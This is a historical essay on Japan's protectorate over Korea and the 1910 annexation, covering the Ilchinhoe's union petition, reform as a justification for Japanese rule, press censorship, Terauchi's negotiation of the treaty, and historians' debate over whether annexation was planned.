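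Earlier historians often saw the Ilchinhoe as a Japanese tool. Yamabe Kentarō, writing in 1966, thought it had no real substance, and the Korean historian Cho Hang-nae argued that Japanese advisers constantly controlled it from behind the scenes. But Lone points out that it had fixed its platform long before Uchida first met Song in October 1906. Lone also finds that Uchida and his supporters did little to change the Japanese government's conduct. In June 1908 the British consul-general reported that Itō considered the Ilchinhoe patriotic and believed its whole membership would resist any proposal for annexation.

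Itō's prediction about the leaders was wrong, but he had watched them closely and did not think Japan could simply give them orders. The view that the Ilchinhoe was Japan's tool is therefore weak for its early years, when it had its own aims and a large following. It is stronger from late 1906, when the leaders came to depend on Japanese money, and strongest for the petition.

### Yi Wan-yong and his rivals

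Yi Wan-yong changed foreign patrons as power in Seoul shifted. He served in the cabinet that took office under Russian protection in 1896, but accepted Japan's treaty in 1905 and was prime minister two years later. His critics say he would sign anything to stay in office. A kinder view is that he gave up what he thought Korea had already lost to save the rest. His attempt in 1905 to keep Itō out of internal administration supports this view, as does his readiness in 1907 to sacrifice Gojong for the state.

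The kinder view is weakened by his later decisions to sign away what he had tried to save, first control of internal administration and then the state itself. He may have believed each time that refusing would make things worse, but he also stayed in office and had become so unpopular that he depended on Japanese protection.

Yi and Song both worked with Japan, but they were rivals. Yi was an aristocrat, whereas most Ilchinhoe members came from families that the aristocracy despised. Suh argues that the aristocracy's grip on power, which Yi's cabinet represented, blocked the Ilchinhoe's leaders, who petitioned for union to overcome it with Japanese help. In 1909, after Song had left the cabinet, they even allied briefly with anti-Japanese groups to bring Yi down. Since Yi was already cooperating with Japan, this alliance suggests that they cared a good deal about who would hold office.

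### The petition of 4 December 1909

In August 1909 Yi Yong-gu and Song took on another Japanese adviser, Sugiyama Shigemaru, a political fixer with access to Katsura, the prime minister. Nishio's *日韓合邦運動と杉山茂丸* (1973) bases its account of their dealings on a pamphlet that Sugiyama wrote in 1923. Sugiyama claimed that he had refused the post until Katsura and Komura, the foreign minister, told him it might be very useful under the right conditions. His contract obliged the two Koreans to agree with any opinion he gave them.

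According to Sugiyama, Komura explained that the protectorate treaty prevented Japan from proposing a union, so one could happen only if Korea asked first, like a woman proposing marriage to a man. When Sugiyama asked whether Japan could refuse such a proposal, Komura said it could not. Katsura thought it impossible that Koreans would ask anyone to take their country. Sugiyama took this as encouragement to prove him wrong.

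Sugiyama is a doubtful witness. He wrote long afterwards, when former Ilchinhoe members were accusing him of deceiving them, and in a later memoir he told readers to discount his recollections by 20 or 30 per cent. Nishio nevertheless believes that the ministers steered him. In an account published by the Kokuryūkai, Sugiyama also arranges the petition after a talk with Katsura and then tells Uchida to draft it.

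After An Chung-gŭn killed Itō in October, the Ilchinhoe's leaders decided to act. On 4 December they addressed petitions to Sunjong, Yi Wan-yong and Sone, the Resident-General, in the name of Yi Yong-gu and a million members. In the petitions they described Korea as no longer having the form of a state, and argued that the strong prevailed over the weak, that union would bring peace to East Asia, and that Koreans and Japanese shared their ancestry and culture. They asked Japan to preserve the imperial house and give Koreans the same political rights as Japanese.

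It also issued a public statement that reflected Yi Yong-gu's own views more closely. He wanted a *chŏnghappang*, or "political union", which Nishio understands as a federation. In a union of two states, each can keep its own institutions. Austria and Hungary, for example, shared a monarch, an army and a foreign ministry but had separate parliaments. Absorption would have left Koreans with no institutions of their own and only the rights Japan chose to give them.

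Some Japanese had also imagined a union of equals or an arrangement like Austria-Hungary. The diplomat Kurachi had chosen the word *heigō* for annexation partly to rule out both ideas. The Japanese cabinet had adopted annexation as its policy in July, so the Ilchinhoe was asking for something Japan had already rejected. The petition also gave the Ilchinhoe no way to enforce its conditions, so Japan could use the request and ignore the terms.

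Ordinary members may not have known this. In a 1920 letter, former members recalled that many had worried about what would follow a union. According to the letter, Sugiyama's agent had told a meeting that Katsura and Komura privately intended an equal agreement between the two sovereigns and equal rights for both peoples. The former members had an obvious reason to blame Sugiyama, but the promises they described match what the Ilchinhoe had publicly requested.

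### Korean opposition and Japan's response

The Ilchinhoe lost much of its remaining support because of the petition. Many provincial members left, and the leaders had to adopt a slogan supporting the Korean court, although the organisation had helped remove Gojong two years earlier. Yi Wan-yong's cabinet was already looking for a chance to exclude the Ilchinhoe, and a union on the Ilchinhoe's terms would have put his rivals in Japan's favour. He evidently opposed the petitioners more than the loss of independence, since he signed the annexation treaty the following August.

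A telegram to Terauchi on 15 December gave a Japanese official's view of how much money it would take to change opinion in Seoul and weaken the arguments against the Ilchinhoe. The historian Hilary Conroy translated it as "too much money", while Lone reads the Japanese as meaning it would not take much. On either reading, Japanese officials knew that opinion in the capital was hostile and were discussing whether money could change it.

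The Ilchinhoe had to submit its petition four times before it was accepted on 16 December. Katsura had been reluctant, but Yamagata and Terauchi persuaded him to have Sone receive it. Terauchi wanted the annexation to look voluntary. He also feared stirring up a political dispute in Korea, so he intended Japan to receive the petition but not act on it at once.

### Whether the petition led to annexation

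The Japanese cabinet had adopted the policy of annexation five months before the petition, so the petition did not cause the annexation, but Nishio argues that it hastened it. The July decision called only for annexation "at a suitable time", and Japan still had to get around its promises to protect Korea. Nishio thinks the cabinet was already counting on the union movement, because a line accompanying the decision refers to a file on union between Japan and Korea. This is weak evidence, since the line may only record where the document was kept.

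His argument about the promises is better. A Korean request gave Japan an answer to anyone who complained that it had guaranteed Korea's independence. But Japan waited more than eight months after receiving the petition, and in that time it replaced Sone, took over the police and reached its agreement with Russia. If Japan was mainly concerned with foreign relations, as *Politics of Annexation* holds, that would also explain the delay better than anything the Ilchinhoe did.

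The Ilchinhoe's petition served mainly as a pretext, and the organisation may have helped Japan more as a threat to Yi Wan-yong. In April 1910 Song repeatedly told Terauchi that he would form a cabinet if Yi proved troublesome. Sugiyama described a plan for the Ilchinhoe to seize power if Yi refused annexation. Yi therefore had reason to think that refusing would only hand his office to Song. This could have made the final negotiations easier, but there is no good evidence that it made them happen sooner.

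### Dissolution

On 12 September 1910, two weeks after the annexation took effect, the Ilchinhoe received an order to dissolve, and did so on 25 September. According to Chandra, it was dissolved because an organisation built to reform Korea from below could have challenged Japan's centralised rule. Terauchi had already distanced himself from its Japanese patrons. When Sugiyama telegraphed to ask what his friends in Seoul should do, Terauchi replied that their conduct did not concern him.

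Song received the title of viscount. Yi Yong-gu fell ill and went to Suma, on the Japanese coast near Kobe, for treatment. In March 1911 he wrote to one of Uchida's associates to ask whether their Japanese friends had been deceived, or whether he and Song had. In their letter of 1920, the former members wrote that Yi, on his deathbed, had told Sugiyama that he had been deceived. They complained that Koreans still did not have equal rights and asked Sugiyama to kill himself. Sugiyama replied that he entirely agreed with them, and three years later he published his pamphlet.

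## Reform as a justification for Japanese rule

Japan's supporters defended the protectorate by arguing that Korea needed reform and that only Japan could carry it out. They seldom defended it as a conquest. Even the 1907 agreement, which gave Itō a veto over Korean laws, listed among its aims to "promote the welfare of her people", according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database. Many critics of Japanese rule also thought Korea was badly governed, so the argument cannot be dismissed as propaganda.

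### The case for Japanese rule

Its advocates reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Korea's rulers governed it badly.
2. Its weakness attracted other powers, which endangered Japan and the region.
3. Koreans could not reform the country themselves.
4. Japan had the ability and the will to do it for them.
5. Japan should therefore govern Korea until Koreans could govern it well.

*In Korea with Marquis Ito* (Ladd 1908) is the fullest version of this justification in English. George Trumbull Ladd, a Yale professor, spent two months in Korea in the spring of 1907 as Itō's guest. Complaints about Japanese rule, many from American missionaries, worried Itō, and he wanted help answering them. He told Ladd that he sympathised with the Koreans' wish for independence and would think less of them without it, but that he opposed anyone who plotted with foreigners. In speeches in Japan that August, Itō said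 the aim was to benefit both nations, not to let the stronger exploit the weaker.

Ladd concluded that Korea was "capable of reform" but not yet of governing itself. He admitted that his book was a defence of Japan, but claimed to have had unusual opportunities to learn the truth. Those opportunities came mostly from the Japanese side. Stevens, the diplomatic adviser, helped with the historical half of the book, Itō's private secretary translated the documents, and the editor of the *Seoul Press*, an English-language newspaper close to the Residency-General, escorted him to Korea. The book is therefore good evidence of how Itō wanted foreigners to see his work, but not of what Koreans thought of it.

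The Residency-General also made its own case in English. Its annual reports, listed in Wetherall's *Korea, Chosen, and Tyosen reports* (2007), all had *Reforms and Progress in Korea* in their titles. The first, a 140-page report covering 1907, appeared in December 1908. The Residency General's *The material progress of Korea for [the] last five years (1905-1910)* (1910) came out in June 1910, two months before the annexation.

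George Kennan, an American journalist, supported Japan's aims but was disappointed with the results. His influential readers included Theodore Roosevelt, who wrote to him disputing one of his articles about the peace with Russia (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to George Kennan*). A chapter title in *How Journalists Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2024) sums up his picture of Korea as a "degenerate state" with Japan as its "gracious savior".

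Yet Kennan thought Japan had made three mistakes since 1904, according to the Wairarapa Age (1906), a New Zealand newspaper. Japan had tried to combine Korean independence with effective Japanese control, put economic development before the removal of corrupt officials, and let tens of thousands of Japanese settle in Korea before there were courts to handle their disputes with Koreans. Korean courts had no jurisdiction over the settlers, and half a dozen Japanese consuls could not even hear all the complaints. Kennan's remedy was to give Koreans justice and protect their rights. If Japan did that, he wrote, it could safely allow a Russian political agency in every town.

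### Critics who also wanted reform

Homer Hulbert, the American teacher who carried Gojong's letter to Washington, had criticised Korean misrule for years. In February 1904 he wrote that genuine independence also meant "a liberation from evil influences within". Ladd quoted this to suggest that Hulbert had changed his mind once he was working for the emperor. The emperor's commissions are a good reason to read Hulbert's later work with care, but he could consistently think the Korean government bad and still not want a foreign power to replace it.

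Later in 1904, *The Korea Review*, the magazine Hulbert edited in Seoul, argued that Korea could stay independent only by proving that its independence was worth more to Japan than its absorption. This appeal to Japan's interests failed. In *The Passing of Korea* (1906), Hulbert put his hopes in education instead.

McKenzie attacked the claim that Japan governed for the Koreans' benefit. The burned villages he described in *The Tragedy of Korea* are the strongest evidence against it, because villagers who had lost their houses were unlikely to see new roads and schools as compensation.

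Some Koreans wanted the reforms without Japanese rule. In 1906 they founded the Korean Self-Strengthening Society under Yun Ch'i-ho, a former leader of the Independence Club. The society promoted schools and industry to make Korea strong enough to recover its independence. Japan, too, had said it would end the protectorate once Korea was strong enough. In August 1907, after the society had opposed Gojong's abdication, the Korean government dissolved it.

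### Misgovernment and the danger to Japan

The advocates were largely right that Korea was misgoverned, as the county magistrates and the debased coinage had shown. This meant that Korea needed a better government, but Japan still had to show that it would provide one.

The danger to Japan was real in 1904, when it was competing with Russia for control of the peninsula, but it was much smaller by 1907. Ladd himself wrote that Japan's agreements with Britain, France and Russia had made it almost certain that none of them would interfere in Korea for some years. Japan therefore took control of Korea's lawmaking just as the foreign threat that was supposed to justify it was receding. Japan already controlled Korea's foreign relations and had an army there. Even if the agreements lasted only because Japan was in control, as a defender could argue, it is hard to see why keeping Russia out also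 required control over domestic matters such as land-tax law.

### Whether Koreans could reform their own country

George Foulk, an American naval officer in Seoul, complained in 1884 that "the greatest error" in foreign reports was the claim that Koreans bitterly opposed Western progress. Johnson quotes him at the start of *Early American Perceptions of Korea and Washington's Korea Policy, 1882-1905*.

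According to Nahm, Japan proposed to China in June 1894 that the two countries reform Korea together, and China refused. Japanese troops then installed a reform cabinet, so its measures are poor evidence of what Korea would have done alone. But Korean ministers drafted many of the measures, including the abolition of slavery and of the old civil service examinations. These changes outlasted the pro-Japanese cabinet, which fell in 1896.

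Gojong's government carried out further reforms with less foreign direction. In 1898 it began a national land survey, which covered 218 of about 330 counties before it stopped in 1904. An electric railway opened in Seoul in 1899, six years before the protectorate. The survey was the more important of the two, because a government that knew who owned the land could tax it more fairly and rely less on magistrates' reports.

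The best evidence for Japan's side is that Gojong dissolved the Independence Club in 1898, when its demands threatened his power, and no other institution could make him continue political reform. Korea could build a tramway and survey its fields, but it had not found a way to limit its emperor's power. Japan did limit it, but took that power for itself rather than giving it to a Korean parliament.

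Education is the clearest case against the claim that Koreans could not reform. By 1910 Korea had around 2,000 private schools, founded by Koreans and missionaries, and only about 100 state and state-aided primary schools. Many of the private schools were small and short of trained teachers, but their number shows that Koreans wanted modern education without being forced to accept it. From August 1908 private schools needed government approval, and the government could ban their textbooks. Some supervision was reasonable, but the rules also let officials suppress patriotic teaching.

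### Who paid and who gained

Japan did improve some services. Ladd visited a primary school in Busan with 170 pupils. Its timetable, which he considered typical of the best the Japanese had encouraged, included Korean history, arithmetic and, for the oldest pupils, international law. The government also set aside $50,000 a year for the capital's roads. One of the first modern roads outside Seoul ran from Jeonju to the port of Gunsan, through some of the country's best rice land. Korean farmers could use it, but it especially helped merchants shipping rice to Japan.

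Koreans bore much of the cost of reform. In 1907 the interest on Korea's public debt, most of which went to Japanese lenders, was more than the government put into its school programme. That February, people in Daegu began a national campaign to pay off the debt through donations, asking men to give up tobacco for three months and contribute what they saved. The campaign raised only a small part of the money needed, but its supporters clearly saw the loans as a danger to Korea.

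Japan also contributed by paying for the garrison army and agreeing in 1908 to lend Korea almost 20 million yen without interest over several years. The loan seemed generous, but much of it paid for the Japanese officials whom the 1907 agreement had placed in the Korean government. Korea would have to repay the money even though its ministers had never been free to refuse these officials.

Japanese businesses did well under the new mining laws. Between September 1906 and December 1908 the government granted more than 200 mining concessions to Japanese, 47 to Koreans and 29 to other foreigners. Japanese applicants probably had more capital and technical knowledge, which could explain part of the difference without favouritism. But the size of the gap is some evidence against the idea that the reforms were mainly for Koreans.

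The number of Japanese residents also rose by more than half in under two years. There were 81,657 in January 1907, according to Ladd, and 126,168 by the end of 1908, according to Residency-General figures in The Japan Times' *100 Years Ago* (2010). They made up a little over 1 per cent of Korea's population but almost a tenth of Seoul's. Ladd argued that Japanese farmers gave Koreans "object-lessons" in better methods and that immigration was unlikely to increase much, but neither point would have reassured Koreans who had lost land to settlers and could not get a hearing.

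### Land and the Oriental Development Company

Japanese and Korean interests conflicted most directly over land. In 1904 Japan asked Korea to give a Japanese subject named Nagamori a fifty-year right to reclaim and farm waste and fallow land across the country. He would have paid nothing for the concession and no ordinary taxes for five years. Kennan reported that the land was thought to make up at least a fifth of Korea, and possibly a third. Koreans protested so strongly that Japan dropped the scheme. Kennan thought that Koreans needed security for the money they already earned, and that the proposal convinced them that Japan would exploit them too, as their own officials already did.

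The Japanese army's land claims caused similar anger. Critics valued the land it had marked out near Seoul at 6 million yen. Ladd replied that an investigation had put its market value at 750,000 to 1 million yen. Even at that value, the land was worth more than the government was spending on its school programme.

In 1908 Japan founded the Oriental Development Company to buy and manage land in Korea, lend money and settle Japanese farmers there. The Korean government took 3 million yen of the company's 10 million yen nominal capital in shares and paid for them with state land. As a shareholder it could expect dividends, but it did not control the company. The tenants who farmed the land had no shares, and many claimed long-standing rights to it.

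Frog in Well's *Primary Sources Modern Korean History*, a guide for students, calls the company a "land development and expropriation company". "Expropriation" oversimplifies its first two years, because its first large holdings came from the Korean state and it brought over few farmers before annexation. But the state could not freely refuse to hand over the land. The company was better organised than Nagamori's scheme and made less extravagant claims, but Koreans had much less power to stop it after the 1907 agreement.

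### How success and failure both justified control

Supporters cited Korea's progress as a reason for Japan to stay. In October 1905 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine listed new railways, open fisheries and a better currency, and claimed that such a beginning was "impossible but with the vigorous advice of Japan". Ladd, in *Economic and Social Changes in Korea*, later found the progress "distinctly encouraging" compared with conditions before the war with Russia, and especially before July 1907, when Japan "took control of all Korean affairs".

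Ladd and Kennan treated Japan's failures in Korea as a reason for more Japanese control. When Itō could not purify Gojong's court, Ladd concluded that reform was impossible under that emperor and welcomed the greater power over the palace that Japan gained in 1907. Kennan blamed Japan's early disappointment partly on its attempt to leave Korea independent.

Ladd's answer to the charge that the Japanese had revived torture let Japan take credit for reforms without accepting responsibility for abuses. He called the charge ridiculous because, before July 1907, the Residency-General had no power to interfere when Korean officials punished Korean criminals. Yet Japanese police advisers and judicial officers were already involved in Korean trials before then.

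It can be reasonable to continue an intervention because it is working, or to strengthen it because it is not. A doctor may do either with a treatment, but the patient can seek a second opinion or dismiss the doctor. Korea had neither option, and the 1905 treaty set no measurable result that would end the protectorate.

Ladd's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with an eventual return to self-government. He was inclined to believe that in fifty years the distinction between ordinary Koreans and Japanese in Korea would have almost disappeared, which would leave hardly any separate Korean nation to govern itself. He also wrote that robbers, rebellious former soldiers, fortune-tellers and some others would "have to submit, reform, or be exterminated". After annexation, the colonial government kept "Reforms and Progress" in the title of its annual report until the volume for 1921–22.

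### Press control and the surviving record

Censorship makes the results of Japanese rule harder to judge. The Japanese army had controlled Korean newspapers during the war with Russia. In July 1907, the month of Gojong's abdication, the Korean government issued a newspaper law that required publishers to get a licence and let officials suspend newspapers. Korean editors could no longer safely print what they knew about land seizures or the fighting.

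Ernest Bethell, a British journalist, was harder to silence. In 1904 he had founded the English-language *Korea Daily News* and its Korean counterpart, the *Taehan Maeil Sinbo*, which became the most widely read newspaper in Korea. As a British subject, he was under British consular jurisdiction. Korean and Japanese officials could not prosecute him, so the Residency-General had to ask Britain, Japan's ally, to act.

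In October 1907 a British consular court ordered Bethell to give security for six months' good behaviour. In April 1908 the government amended the newspaper law so that it could seize Korean-language papers owned by foreigners. That June a British judge sentenced Bethell to three weeks in prison for articles that, in the judge's view, encouraged disorder. One was about Stevens, whom Koreans had killed in San Francisco in March after he praised Japan's protectorate to American reporters. Bethell died in May 1909. After the annexation, his Korean-language newspaper became an organ of the colonial government.

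Bethell's newspapers were not always reliable. George Heber Jones, an American missionary who supported Itō's plans, published an eyewitness account of Korean soldiers firing on a crowd in Seoul. Ladd reports that the Korean edition then attacked Jones and misrepresented what he had said and done, and that the editor had to retract and apologise after Jones complained through the American and British consuls-general. Ladd was hardly neutral, since Jones had supplied material for his book. But the apology suggests that the paper had gone too far, and that a false story could be corrected without closing the newspaper.

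The Residency-General also acted against Japanese critics who thought Itō too mild. Lone notes that the *Keijō Nippō*, a Japanese newspaper in Seoul, was repeatedly banned in 1908 for criticising Itō's policy.

Few outsiders could fill the gaps in the official account. According to The Japan Times, Korea had only 757 Western residents at the end of 1908, and 237 of them were missionaries, who needed good relations with the authorities to continue their work. The Residency-General had no such constraint, and its annual reports were available in English, so foreign readers could find figures on new schools much more easily than information about what Koreans had lost.

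## The annexation of 1910 and whether it was planned

The Japanese cabinet secretly adopted annexation as its policy on 6 July 1909, and Terauchi signed the treaty thirteen months later. By then Itō, who had run the protectorate for most of its existence, had agreed to end it and had been killed by a Korean assassin. Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about when Japan's leaders first intended to annex Korea and whether Itō ever wanted anything else.

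### The decision of 1909

Katsura became prime minister again on 14 July 1908, with a cabinet dominated by bureaucrats rather than party politicians, according to Shingetsu News Agency's *Taro Katsura and the Annexation of Korea* (2023). Komura returned as foreign minister, and in the spring of 1909 he had the diplomat Kurachi draft a policy of annexation. On 10 April Komura and Katsura took the draft to Itō in Tokyo, prepared for an argument, but he agreed to it.

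Itō had reasons to be discouraged. In January and February he had taken Sunjong on tours of the country by train, hoping that Koreans would accept the protectorate if their emperor visibly supported it. Lone doubts that Sunjong could have convinced anyone, and cites a joke repeated in a British report that the emperor was not really slow-witted but needed exercise, having not taken a step for fifteen years. In Japan, a member of the Diet who wanted annexation criticised Itō for two hours, and in February Sone accused another Japanese official, Kiuchi Jūshirō, of supplying the material. By March Uchida, the Ilchinhoe's adviser, had left the Residency-General to campaign for annexation full-time.

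Itō resigned in June. In a policy adopted on 6 July, the cabinet called annexation the surest way to establish Japan's power on the peninsula and complained that relations with Korean officials and people were still unsatisfactory. It set no date for annexation, but until a suitable time came, Japan was to strengthen its hold by keeping troops in Korea, sending as many gendarmes and police as possible, and bringing in more settlers.

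Six days later, Itō and Sone obtained the memorandum that transferred Korea's courts and prisons to Japan until they were "complete". The promise to return them was almost worthless, because Japan intended to abolish the Korean state. Itō had known of that intention since April, but the Korean ministers who argued over the promise for three days presumably did not.

In October Itō went to Harbin, in Manchuria, to meet the Russian finance minister. He worried that talks with Russia would alarm Britain, so on 1 October he asked for Komura to brief the British ambassador. On 26 October An Chung-gŭn shot and killed Itō at Harbin station. JACAR's *Death of Prince Ito Hirobumi, the President of the Privy Council* (1909) records the event and includes the draft of the official announcement. At his trial, An told the Japanese court that Itō had betrayed the Japanese emperor's promise to protect Korean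 independence. Japan executed An in March 1910. Katsura said that the Japanese had long been watching Koreans in China, so Lone calls it an unanswered question how An got so close.

Samurai Archives' *Colonial Korea*, an encyclopaedia article, claims that the killing spurred Japan to go ahead with existing plans. That is possible, but the cabinet had decided on annexation, with Itō's agreement, more than three months before his death, and it waited ten months after his death to carry out the decision. Itō's death mattered more because it removed the only elder statesman with enough experience of Korea and enough standing in Tokyo to press for milder terms.

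### Terauchi's negotiation

Sone was still uneasy about the preparations for annexation when he wrote to Katsura in March 1910. Terauchi replaced him in May and remained minister of war. The National Diet Library traces the annexation treaty to a memorandum for a cabinet meeting on 3 June. The cabinet also decided that, after annexation, Japan's constitution would not apply in Korea for the time being and a governor-general answerable to the emperor would rule by ordinance. It made these decisions more than two months before Japan asked the Korean government to accept annexation. The National Archives of Japan lists 36 items in the cabinet's file on annexation for 1909–10, including a written policy for carrying it out.

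Terauchi reached Seoul on 23 July and put the proposal to Yi Wan-yong on 16 August. Yi asked for the country to keep its name and for the emperor to become a king. Terauchi agreed to the title of king, which was higher than the "grand duke" Tokyo had in mind, but the country became Chōsen, the Japanese form of its older name.

The fullest account of the next few days comes from Terauchi's side. Komatsu Midori (1919), the Residency-General's former head of foreign affairs, recalled them in *韓國併合事情*. On 18 August Yi took the draft to his cabinet. The interior and finance ministers agreed readily, but the education minister, Yi Yong-sik, a leading Confucian scholar, opposed annexation on principle. He said that ministers should die when their ruler is humiliated, and would hardly listen to the explanation.

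Yi Wan-yong did not need Yi Yong-sik's vote, but feared he would make a scene in front of the emperor. The cabinet therefore decided to send Yi Yong-sik to visit flood victims in the countryside and inspect schools on the way. He guessed the reason and pleaded illness. On the day of the imperial conference, a very tall Japanese interpreter named Kawakami visited him, supposedly to ask after his health, and kept him talking.

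The prime minister also worried that the court might refuse to give him full powers, so he asked Terauchi to speak to the imperial household minister and the grand chamberlain personally. On 21 August Terauchi told both men that the plan was already settled and that they should make sure the procedure went smoothly. Terauchi wanted the emperor to summon representatives of every interest, so that the decision would look unanimous. When asked for his opinion, Gojong replied that he took no part in politics and had no opinion to give.

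At about two in the afternoon of 22 August, Sunjong met four ministers, a prince representing the imperial family, a senior statesman and his chief military aide. He announced that he would transfer his right to rule, signed the document giving Yi full powers and had it sealed. Nobody objected to the treaty. Yi took his papers to Terauchi's residence at four, and they had signed the treaty by five. Yi made requests about employment for the people, the treatment of the imperial house and the importance of education, and Terauchi gave him assurances.

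Komatsu wanted to present the transfer as orderly and voluntary, and some of his details are wrong. He writes that the conference was over when Kawakami left at around noon, but he also says it began at two. He claims that Korea had almost no debts, which ignores its loans from Japan. But the story of Yi Yong-sik is probably true in outline, because it weakens the claim of unanimous consent that Komatsu was trying to support. Komatsu tries to soften the story by adding that Yi Yong-sik accepted the treaty after someone explained its generous terms to him.

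Terauchi already directed the government he was negotiating with, through his veto, its Japanese vice-ministers and, since June, the Kempeitai's command of its police. He had also helped Yi obtain the powers that Yi then presented to him. The preamble, which appears in Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty of Annexation to Japan* (1913), nevertheless describes the two men as the plenipotentiaries of two emperors, as if each represented an independent side. An official in Yi's position could bargain over titles and pensions, but he had no realistic way to refuse the treaty.

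### The treaty and the public explanation

The *Treaty Regarding the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), in "The World and Japan" Database, opens by citing the "special and close relations" between the two countries. Its eight articles contain little about how Japan would govern. In the first two, Sunjong cedes his sovereignty and the Japanese emperor accepts it. Three articles promise titles and money to the imperial family, its relatives and Koreans whom Japan considered deserving. Japan then takes over the whole administration, promises to protect Koreans who obey its laws, and agrees to employ loyal and qualified Koreans as far as circumstances allow. The last article brings the treaty into force on publication, which came a week after the signing.

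The treaty gave specific personal benefits to the people who had to approve it. On the day of signing, Sunjong sent word that he had heard his annual grant would stay the same, and he asked Japan not to cut his household staff too sharply. The treaty promised ordinary Koreans protection if they obeyed, but gave them no political rights.

Japan told foreign governments in its declaration that, after more than four years of reform, the existing system had "not proved entirely equal to the duty of preserving public order" ("The World and Japan" Database). It added that suspicion and misgiving filled the peninsula, so only fundamental change could bring peace.

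The claim about public order is weak, since clashes with the Righteous Armies had almost stopped by then. Soon after the annexation, an editor from the London *Times* came to Seoul expecting to hear gunfire. According to Komatsu, he saw so few soldiers that he asked Terauchi whether he had any troops there. Japan had also taken over the Korean police only two months before the annexation, which was too little time to judge whether the new arrangement could keep order.

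Japan was right that Koreans distrusted it, but Japanese rule had caused much of this distrust. The public explanation also left out the main reason given in the secret 1909 policy, which was to secure Japan's power.

### How to recognise a plan

If Japan planned the annexation, its leaders chose it as their goal early on and designed the intermediate steps to reach it. They may instead have held it as a distant aim with no fixed date, which they would welcome if conditions allowed but did not organise their policy around. Or they may have dealt with one problem after another and turned to annexation only when other arrangements disappointed them.

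The agreements of 1904 to 1910 fit all of these explanations, because each agreement gave Japan more control, whatever its leaders ultimately wanted. Public denials prove little, since leaders planning annexation would have denied it. Confidential papers from before 1909 are better evidence, especially if their writers were frank about other matters. Historians can also look at what Japan did when it had a chance to annex Korea, and whether it passed over a milder measure that would have solved its stated problem.

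The surviving papers are not always complete. When Tokutomi Sohō edited a biography of Katsura in 1917, he cut the words "To have the Korean emperor and government commit an indiscretion" from one passage. The historian Yamabe Kentarō restored them in 1966. Lone, who reports this, does not explain Tokutomi's motive. The phrase suggests that someone had considered using a Korean mistake as a pretext. Because it was cut, historians should be cautious about arguing from gaps in the published documents.

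### The cabinet decisions of 1904 and 1905

The case for an early plan depends mainly on what the Japanese cabinet decided during the war with Russia.

| Date | Decision on Korea | Place of annexation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 1904 | Take real power of protection in political and military affairs, and control defence, diplomacy, finance, railways and communications | Not mentioned |
| 8 April 1905 | Obtain a treaty giving Japan control of foreign relations, and station a resident to supervise Korea's administration | Not mentioned |
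| 27 October 1905 | Conclude the treaty, or proclaim a protectorate without one | Not mentioned |
| 12 July 1907 | Take control of internal government | Not adopted |
| 6 July 1909 | Annex Korea at a suitable time | Adopted |
| 3 June 1910 | Govern annexed Korea by ordinance | Preparations for it |

In May 1904 the Japanese cabinet considered the February protocol a useful start but wanted firmer agreements. It doubted that Korea could stay independent for long, and linked Korea's survival to Japan's security. Its programme also included opportunities for Japanese farmers and businesses. Megata's appointment, the takeover of the telegraph and the treaty of 1905 all followed this programme closely, so they were not improvised.

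In April 1905, seven months before the treaty, the Japanese cabinet decided that its representative should supervise Korea's administration. Japan had therefore already planned to extend its authority beyond diplomacy when it signed the treaty, in which the ambiguous word *moppara* appeared to limit that authority.

None of this shows a plan to annex. Samurai Archives, drawing on the historian Peter Duus, describes the policy of May 1904 as protection that would leave the Korean court and government largely in place. In July 1904 Komura wrote that Korea should come "in fact" within Japan's sphere of sovereignty. The phrase "in fact" suggests that he would have been satisfied with control without formal title, although the word "sovereignty" could support the view that annexation was planned early. These papers were secret and contain blunt judgments of Korea, so the cabinet had little reason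 to leave out a decision to annex if it had already made one.

### Yi Tae-jin's longer plan

Yi Tae-jin, the historian who found that the 1905 treaty lacked a ratification, dates the project much earlier. His chapter in *One Hundred Years after Japan's Forced Annexation of Korea* traces it to Yoshida Shōin, who taught in the domain of Chōshū, in western Japan, and advocated conquering Korea. Yoshida's students included many of the men who later led the new Japanese state, Itō among them, and in Yi's view they eventually put his teaching into practice. After the treaty of 1905, Itō sent a messenger to report the news at Yoshida's grave. Terauchi, also from Chōshū, boasted in 1910 that he had done what the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi had failed to do when he invaded Korea in the 1590s.

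Yi also points to a change in how Japan made treaties. Before the war with China in 1894, Japan generally followed the proper forms with Korea because it wanted a firm legal basis for loosening China's hold on the country. It became careless about these forms once it could rely on force. Yi connects the change to the murder of Queen Min in 1895, which he believes Japan's military headquarters organised.

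This is good evidence that Japanese leaders saw Korea as a prize and felt proud when they took it. But the sending of a messenger to his teacher's grave does not prove that Itō had followed his teacher's plan for almost fifty years. In 1873, when Japan's leaders were bitterly divided over whether to confront Korea, Itō sided with those who opposed it, as Kubo (2018) notes in *伊藤博文と明治日本の朝鮮政策*, a thesis on his Korean policy. The best-known supporter of an expedition, Saigō Takamori, was not from Chōshū. Yi's argument better explains why annexation would have appealed to these men than why they chose it in 1909.

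### Conroy and Duus on drift

In a 1960 study of the annexation, the American historian Hilary Conroy looked for a long-term conspiracy and concluded that there was none. He saw Japan's leaders as realists who put national security first and were wary of adventures. In his account, Itō genuinely wanted to reform Korea, but Korean resistance and pressure from Japanese nationalists discredited his moderate approach. His colleagues then accepted a harsher policy that few of them had wanted at first.

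Duus, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1995, gives more weight to events inside Korea. Japanese officials kept looking for Koreans who would carry out reforms on Japan's terms. When these partners lacked support or resisted, Japan intervened more deeply, and the partners lost still more support. Meanwhile, thousands of Japanese traders and settlers, acting for themselves, created interests that their government felt obliged to protect. In this account, these pressures could lead to annexation without any leader foreseeing it.

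Duus explains better than Conroy why milder methods kept failing. Even a minister who sincerely wanted reform lost his authority once Koreans saw him as Japan's agent. But the April 1905 decision is a problem for both accounts, because it shows that Japan meant to supervise Korea's government before Itō's approach had even begun. Drift is a more convincing explanation of the later steps, such as the growth of the Kempeitai during the Righteous Army war, which Itō had not wanted.

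### What Itō wanted

Itō's defenders argue that he offered a real alternative to annexation. In a speech in Seoul in late July 1907, days after obtaining his veto over Korean laws, he said that Japan had no need to annex Korea and that doing so would be very troublesome. He added that Korea needed self-government but could not achieve it without Japanese guidance. In June 1908 he told Cockburn, the British consul-general, that he had warned Tokyo that even the Ilchinhoe would resist annexation. Lone cites Cockburn's report of the conversation. Itō knew that Cockburn would pass his words to Britain, Japan's ally, so he was not speaking in confidence. But if he did warn Tokyo, he was also arguing against annexation within the government.

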